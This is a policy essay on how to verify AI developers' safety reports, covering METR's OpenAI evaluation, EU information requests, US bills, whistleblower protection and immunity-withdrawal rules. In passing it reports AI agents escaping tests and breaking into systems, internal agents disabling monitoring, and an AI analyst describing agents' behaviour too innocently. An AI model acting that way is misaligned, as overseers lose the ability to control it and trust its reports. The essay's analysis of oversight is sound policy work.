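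METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Few evaluators are so open about this pressure, which affects anyone who needs a developer's permission to do the work.

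The investigators had time to read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis, as well as descriptions that made the agents' behaviour sound too innocent. METR noticed no lies, but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

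METR had already compared several developers in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and their answers included information missing from their public documents. The companies could not veto the report, so METR had more control than it later had at OpenAI. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. A questionnaire lets evaluators ask every company the same questions, though someone still has to check the answers.

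### Europe's power to demand answers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and other information by a deadline. If the information is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or that refuses access to a model.

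The word "incomplete" covers omissions directly, unlike the rules for transparency reports in the failed Illinois immunity bill. But officials can prove an answer is incomplete only if they asked a precise question. A developer asked to describe its biological testing can choose which tests to mention, but if officials ask for every biological test it started between March and June, including abandoned ones, leaving one out makes the answer incomplete.

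The Commission first used this power in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, although Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Others went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

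In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were the August letters or new ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission had asked both American companies in October about their agents' break-ins.

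In early November, three months into enforcement, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, so it had asked them how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

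A Commission spokesperson said it has so far only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expect it to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has not fined anyone over an answer, so there is no evidence yet whether the threat of a fine makes answers more complete.

The Commission's authority over these incidents is also uncertain. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* doubt that it covers the break-ins. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the European market. If the experts are right, the Commission may have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to learn about.

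### Two American proposals and who pays the evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to committee. Anthropic has also given members of Congress a private draft of its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

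| | FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | FRONTIER Act: licensed evaluator | Anthropic's draft: registered evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | More than $500m a year from AI, or more than $1bn a year spent on AI research |
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough | The developer and its models, at regular intervals |
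| Reporting | A redacted report and a summary, published within 30 days | To the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months | To the government within 72 hours if a listed risk is imminent |
| Who pays | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer hires the evaluator and presumably pays | Not stated in Baker Botts' summary |

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit resembles the one Illinois will require. A licensed evaluator would have a much broader job than an auditor, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework. Both would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. An evaluator would have to certify that its report omits nothing material and describe any limits on its access. Like Anthropic's registered evaluators, it would have 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office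 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The bill would also ban developers from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in a transparency report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could cover a true summary that leaves out the worst result. Developers would have to explain each redaction publicly and send officials the full text. The bill counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

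Both proposals would override state laws on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act would therefore replace California's incident rules with broader ones, but states could no longer add stricter disclosure rules.

Banning payment by result doesn't make an evaluator independent, because the developer can still hire a different one next year. The FRONTIER Act tries to offset this pressure by revoking an evaluator's licence if a developer it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended a fix.

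Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from each of three developers. If it wrote a critical report about one of them, it would lose that client. If it stayed silent and the problem came out, it would lose its licence and all three clients. When the chance of exposure was below one in three, it would expect to make more money by staying silent. An evaluator with only one client would lose no more by staying silent than by reporting, even if the problem came out. Few developers would meet the threshold for needing a licensed evaluator, so many evaluators could be in this position.

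An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid makes a large difference to the accuracy of their reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

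Congress could copy this by charging developers a fee and letting the Commerce Department assign the evaluators. Repeating measurements would be harder, because an AI evaluation can depend on judgment as well as instruments, and few organisations have the expertise. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

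### Employees and outside researchers

Employees can reveal an omission that no auditor has thought to look for. Suppose 50 people at a developer know about a hidden result and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%, so a sanction of $79 million would outweigh the $50 million gain. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10% and the sanction needed rises to about $520 million. A developer could therefore protect a secret by restricting who sees test results. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same manager.

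California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A report about an alarming biology score could qualify even if the developer has broken no law. But this protection does not cover an engineer outside that group who sees the score. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

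Contracts can silence people too. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips. A federal rule in the United States is less certain. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026 would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such section, but Anthropic's draft includes whistleblower protection.

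None of these measures pays people for coming forward. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine for a single violation would be at most $300,000, which is not much for someone who may be giving up a career in a small industry.

Outside researchers can test a released model without relying on the developer's report, but the developer can close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2024) asks developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Suspension is probably a more common obstacle than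 lawsuits, because testing a safeguard often means sending the kind of request that gets ordinary users banned.

Protection has improved since then, but unevenly. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' problems came mostly from the platforms' own rules. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to for monitoring released models. In return, those evaluators must not misuse user data, endanger the public or disrupt the service, and must follow the company's disclosure policy.

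A company's safe harbour binds only that company, not prosecutors or other businesses whose data a researcher accesses by accident. Most outside researchers have access only to the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, so they are well placed to find weaknesses in those safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. They are not well placed to discover what a model can do without them, or what happened in tests of models the developer never released.

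## Conditions for granting and withdrawing protection

An auditor's discovery of a missing test can end a developer's immunity only if the law makes immunity depend on a complete report. Illinois's failed SB 3444, as posted on the Illinois General Assembly site, has no clause withdrawing immunity if a developer's published documents later prove incomplete. A better rule would have to specify who must prove completeness, how honest and careful the developer must be, how fast it must report, whether it must fix the danger, and when it can lose its protection.

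### California's exception for good-faith statements

California's SB 53 already has a small protection for honest, reasonable mistakes. The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

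Good faith depends on what the speaker believed, while reasonableness depends on whether a careful person in the same position would have said the same thing. Suppose an executive signs a list of 14 biological tests when her staff ran 15. If she checked the list against the computing logs and a software fault had hidden the fifteenth test, she probably meets both conditions. If she never checked, she may have believed the list was complete, but a court could find that belief unreasonable. If she knew about the fifteenth test, she did not act in good faith, even if a lawyer had given her a plausible reason to call it an informal experiment.

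A law that required only good faith would reward executives for not asking questions, because a developer could keep its worst results away from whoever signs the report. If the law required only reasonableness, a court might compare a report with those of other developers. That could set a low standard, since even some of the most detailed reports in 2025 did not fully describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

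The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer could benefit from its own vague drafting. OpenAI called the relevant wording in its safety framework ambiguous. According to Fortune, the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should then have clarified it before releasing the model. If courts accept ambiguity as a reasonable excuse, developers will gain by writing ambiguous frameworks. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks.

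SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove that a statement was honest and reasonable. Suppose 100 developers each have one report in dispute. The records show that 30 reports are complete and 20 are not, but they are too thin to settle the other 50. If the state has to prove an omission, 80 developers keep their protection. If developers have to prove completeness, only 30 do. The first rule rewards poor record-keeping. The second punishes it, but it is hard for developers to prove that nothing is missing.

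A legislature could divide the burden of proof between the developer and anyone challenging its report. The developer would first have to produce its signed list of tests and the computing logs, and would fail to meet its burden if it had no logs. The challenger would then have to identify a missing or altered result, and the developer would have to prove that the result was immaterial or that it had made an honest mistake.

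The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the California exception among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the original penalty would have deterred omissions worth up to $1 million to a developer, compared with $100,000 for the final one. The bill was meant to follow *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, but without the audits SB 53 relies much more heavily on trust.

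A ban on false statements can also lead developers to say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one person argued that the penalty does more good than harm if developers must also say enough about catastrophic risk, which they thought SB 53 probably requires. Another pointed out that developers already have reasons to avoid the subject. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, which gives the worry some support.

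The exception is also narrow. Only the attorney general can sue over these statements (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), and the exception limits only SB 53's own bans. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the complaint's caption cited the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, according to the California Attorney General. SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't by itself defeat claims under those laws.

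Attorney General Rob Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. The disclosures concerned misbehaviour and oversight rather than capability test scores, but other developers can now point to a case in which a government quoted a company's published safety findings in a lawsuit against it.

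### Deadlines, repairs and excluded conduct

A short reporting deadline gets a warning out sooner but can disqualify honest reporters. EPA's Audit Policy originally set a 10-day limit for disclosure. Of the first 274 disclosures under that limit, 53 were late, and about half of those met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. EPA cited this when it extended the limit to 21 days.

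EPA counts its deadline from the day when any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by keeping its managers uninformed. For an AI test, the count could start when a scored run first crosses the developer's danger threshold, which the computing logs would record. The developer could send a short notice within days and the full record a few weeks later, since a complete account of a virology trial takes time to write.

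One of EPA's conditions would do harm if legislators copied it for AI. EPA gives no relief for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, because it wants to reward extra effort. But AI developers may need a duty to test, since a disclosure duty alone can discourage testing. Under EPA's condition, findings from those required tests would go unprotected, even though they are the tests the public most wants developers to run.

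The EPA's 60-day limit for correcting violations would need adapting for AI. A developer can't always remove a dangerous capability from a model, but it can add filters, restrict access or delay the release. A repair condition should therefore name those steps and require the developer to take them before release. For a weakness discovered after release, the deadline could start on the day of discovery.

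An AI rule should deny protection for bad conduct, such as hiding a result, releasing a model despite a known and untreated danger, or repeating an omission. It should not copy EPA's exclusion for possible serious harm, which would rule out most dangerous-capability findings. For repeated omissions, it could follow EPA's rule on repeat violations, which excludes a company that had a closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or a pattern of them across several facilities within five.

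### Whether protection is final

If protection becomes final on the day of publication, a later audit can't affect it. But if a court can withdraw it at any time for any error, a developer can't count on it when deciding whether to publish.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then declare that they will follow the federal rule. They count as complying with the state law only "to the extent" that they meet the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates the state law.

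Protection could also expire when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. Similarly, immunity for one version of a model shouldn't carry over to a version with new tools and weaker filters.

Auditors can also check a developer's conduct later only if the records survive. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a legislature protected developers for ten years, auditors might have nothing to check after the fifth year. Developers should have to keep the records for as long as the protection lasts.

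### What the existing regimes have in common

| Regime | Recipient | Benefit | Exclusions | Check | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | NASA | No fine or suspension; no use of the report in enforcement | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | NASA can question reporters but doesn't verify reports | About 11,000 reports a month in 2025 |
| Environmental Audit Policy | EPA | Up to 100% off the part of the fine for gravity | Serious harm, repeat violations, breaches of orders | EPA decides whether the company met nine conditions | 91.5% of violations in a 1990s sample were reporting or record-keeping failures |
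| Chemical-hazard amnesty | EPA | Fixed penalties, capped at $1 million | Studies the company held back | Possible full penalty for a study found later | More than 10,000 studies and reports |
| Cyber-threat sharing | Government and other companies | Immunity for sharing; limits on regulators' use | Information that isn't about cyber threats | No quality test for protection | Millions of indicators, most lacking context |
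| Suspicious activity reports | US Treasury | Immunity from customers' lawsuits | None for needless reports | Penalties for missing reports | About 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023, with signs of defensive filing |
| Company forecasts | Investors | Immunity from private lawsuits | Initial public offerings, among others | A judge, if someone sues | More forecasts, but judges were more lenient towards long, vague warnings |

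The aviation system and the chemical amnesty probably produced the most useful reports for a comparison with AI, because people described hazards as well as broken rules. Both also gave reporters a fairly predictable benefit. A pilot knows in advance the deadline for reporting and which conduct isn't protected. A chemical company knew how much it would pay for each overdue study, and it risked a much larger penalty if it held one back.

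Companies filed thin or excessive reports where a poor report earned at least as much protection as a good one, as with cyber-threat indicators, bank reports and securities warnings. The environmental policy drew reports about paperwork violations at least partly for a different reason, which is that EPA excluded violations involving serious harm from protection.

This comparison can't show which feature caused which result. Pilots, unlike banks, have their own lives at stake. NASA's reports might be useful because NASA can't punish anyone, because the FAA waives penalties, or because pilots already want to warn each other. The chemical amnesty collected existing studies once, while the other programmes run continuously. The results column also mixes counts of reports with evidence about their content.

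### An illustrative protection

The following rule is an illustration, and no legislature has tested it. It would cover one kind of danger, such as biological misuse, in one version of a model:

- **Benefit:** the developer owes no damages for ordinary carelessness above a fixed sum, which it must insure so that victims receive something. It can still face fines, court orders and claims for recklessness.
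- **Entry:** the developer runs a test with a minimum level of elicitation, publishes a summary, and gives an independent reviewer the full record with a signed list of every run.
- **Provisional period:** protection starts at publication. The reviewer has six months to compare the list with the computing logs.
- **Withdrawal:** a material omission ends the protection back to its first day, even if someone discovers it after the review.
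- **Repair:** the developer has no protection for harm from a danger that it knew about and left without the safeguards promised in its report.

Suppose three developers each suspect that their model would do badly on a thorough biology test. The test costs $2 million and the compulsory insurance costs $10 million. Publishing the worst result costs another $10 million in lost business. The immunity saves a developer $40 million in lawsuits on average. The reviewer checks every report and finds half of the omissions, and the developer is fined $1 million for each one found.

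Developer A publishes every run and adds the safeguards. Its total cost is $22 million, for the test, the insurance and the lost business.

Developer B runs the same test but omits the worst run, which saves it $10 million in business. If immunity were final, B would expect to pay $12.5 million: $2 million for the test, $10 million for insurance, and a 50% chance of the fine. If the reviewer can withdraw immunity, B also has a 50% chance of losing $40 million, which raises its expected cost to $32.5 million.

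Developer C doesn't test, so it gets no immunity and doesn't buy the insurance. It expects lawsuits to cost it only $15 million, because plaintiffs would have less evidence of what it knew.

| Developer | Cost if immunity is final | Cost if an omission ends immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A reports fully | $22m | $22m |
| B omits its worst run | $12.5m | $32.5m |
| C avoids testing | $15m | $15m |

Withdrawal changes B's decision because it adds the value of the immunity to the fine. In the earlier audit calculation, a × d was the chance of catching an omission, s the sanction and g the gain from omitting. If the developer also loses immunity worth V, the condition for honesty becomes:

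a × d × (s + V) ≥ g

B's expected loss from omitting the result is 1 × 0.5 × ($1 million + $40 million) = $20.5 million, about twice the $10 million B gains by omitting it. If B kept its immunity, the expected loss would be only $500,000. The immunity has to be worth at least $19 million for the threat of withdrawal to deter B. If the reviewer found only one omission in ten, the immunity would have to be worth at least $99 million.

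The rule still fails with developer C, whose choice is the cheapest of the three when omissions end immunity. To change that, the government would have to add a penalty of more than $7 million for releasing a model without an adequate test. A missing report would be easy to notice, but C could run a weak test and report it in full. The reviewer would therefore also need the expertise to judge how well the test elicited the model's capabilities.

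The repair condition matters even for A. If A publishes its alarming result but then releases the model without the promised filter, the victims of an attack that the filter would have stopped can sue A as if it had no immunity.

### When protection is too uncertain to matter

A developer may reasonably doubt an immunity that a court can take away years later. If its lawyers value the immunity at only $15 million because of this uncertainty, the developer has less reason to join and less to lose by being dishonest. The left side of the condition falls to $8 million, below the $10 million gain, so omission is profitable again.

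Mistaken findings have a similar effect. If the reviewer wrongly found material omissions in 10% of honest reports, A's expected cost would rise from $22 million to $26.1 million. Honest reporting would remain cheaper than omission until the error rate reached about 26%. A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by defining a material result in advance, for example as any score that crosses a published threshold or changes the developer's stated conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured way to correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions.

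A strict completeness rule could also punish honest mistakes. Suppose a developer does 5,000 scored runs, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being left off the list through a software or clerical error. The chance that at least one is missing is about 39%. If any missing run ended the immunity, careful developers would often lose it over a trivial result. They would also have little reason to disclose a mistake they discovered, because doing so would cost them $40 million. The withdrawal rule therefore needs to let developers correct a report without losing all their protection.

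### A right to correct, and the TREAD Act

American vehicle-safety law protects some people who correct a misleading report from criminal penalties. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, partly because of concerns that manufacturers were not properly reporting possible defects. Under the U.S. Code section *Criminal Penalties*, a person who deliberately misleads the government about a vehicle defect that has killed or seriously injured someone can go to prison for up to 15 years. That person escapes these penalties if they did not know at the time that the violation would result in an accident causing death or serious injury, and if they correct the report within a reasonable time.

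The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had to define a reasonable time for correcting a faulty or missing report. It first chose 21 days. Industry groups asked for at least 30, and one wanted the period to start when someone discovered the error. NHTSA agreed to 30 days but counted them from the date of the faulty report or the failure to report. Federal Register (2001) explains that EPA's policy counts from discovery because it covers companies that may not know they have broken a rule, whereas the TREAD Act's criminal penalty applies only to people who knowingly mislead the government and so have nothing to discover. NHTSA also wanted a deadline short enough to create urgency, because it would be making safety decisions with wrong information until the correction arrived.

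To qualify for protection, a person's correction must identify each faulty or missing report and the rule that required it. It must also supply the correct information or, if the person can't provide it, describe it and explain why they can't.

Nobody had used the provision by June 2023, more than 22 years after it took effect, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). The agency was still seeking to extend the procedure in the summer of 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Perhaps few people broke the law. But the self-reporting model also predicts that violators would not come forward, because they would have to sign a confession to a possible felony in return for protection from only one, rarely used criminal penalty. NHTSA wrote in 2001 that it did not expect the penalty to come up often.

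The TREAD Act is a useful precedent for writing a correction rule, but it provides no evidence that people will use one. An AI version could offer a stronger incentive, since a developer that corrected its report would keep immunity worth $40 million. The developer could have 30 days from discovery to correct an honest mistake, but 30 days from publication if it had knowingly left out a result. EPA's definition of discovery would stop the developer from claiming that only junior staff had known.

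A developer could still misuse the second period by publishing a reassuring report when it launched a model, winning customers, and adding the alarming result on day 29. To prevent this, the law could deny immunity for harm that occurred before the correction and make the developer give up any profit from the delay, much as EPA still collects the economic benefit of a violation. The right to correct would also have to end once the reviewer asked about the missing run. Otherwise, developer B could wait to see whether anyone noticed and disclose the result only when the reviewer was about to find it.
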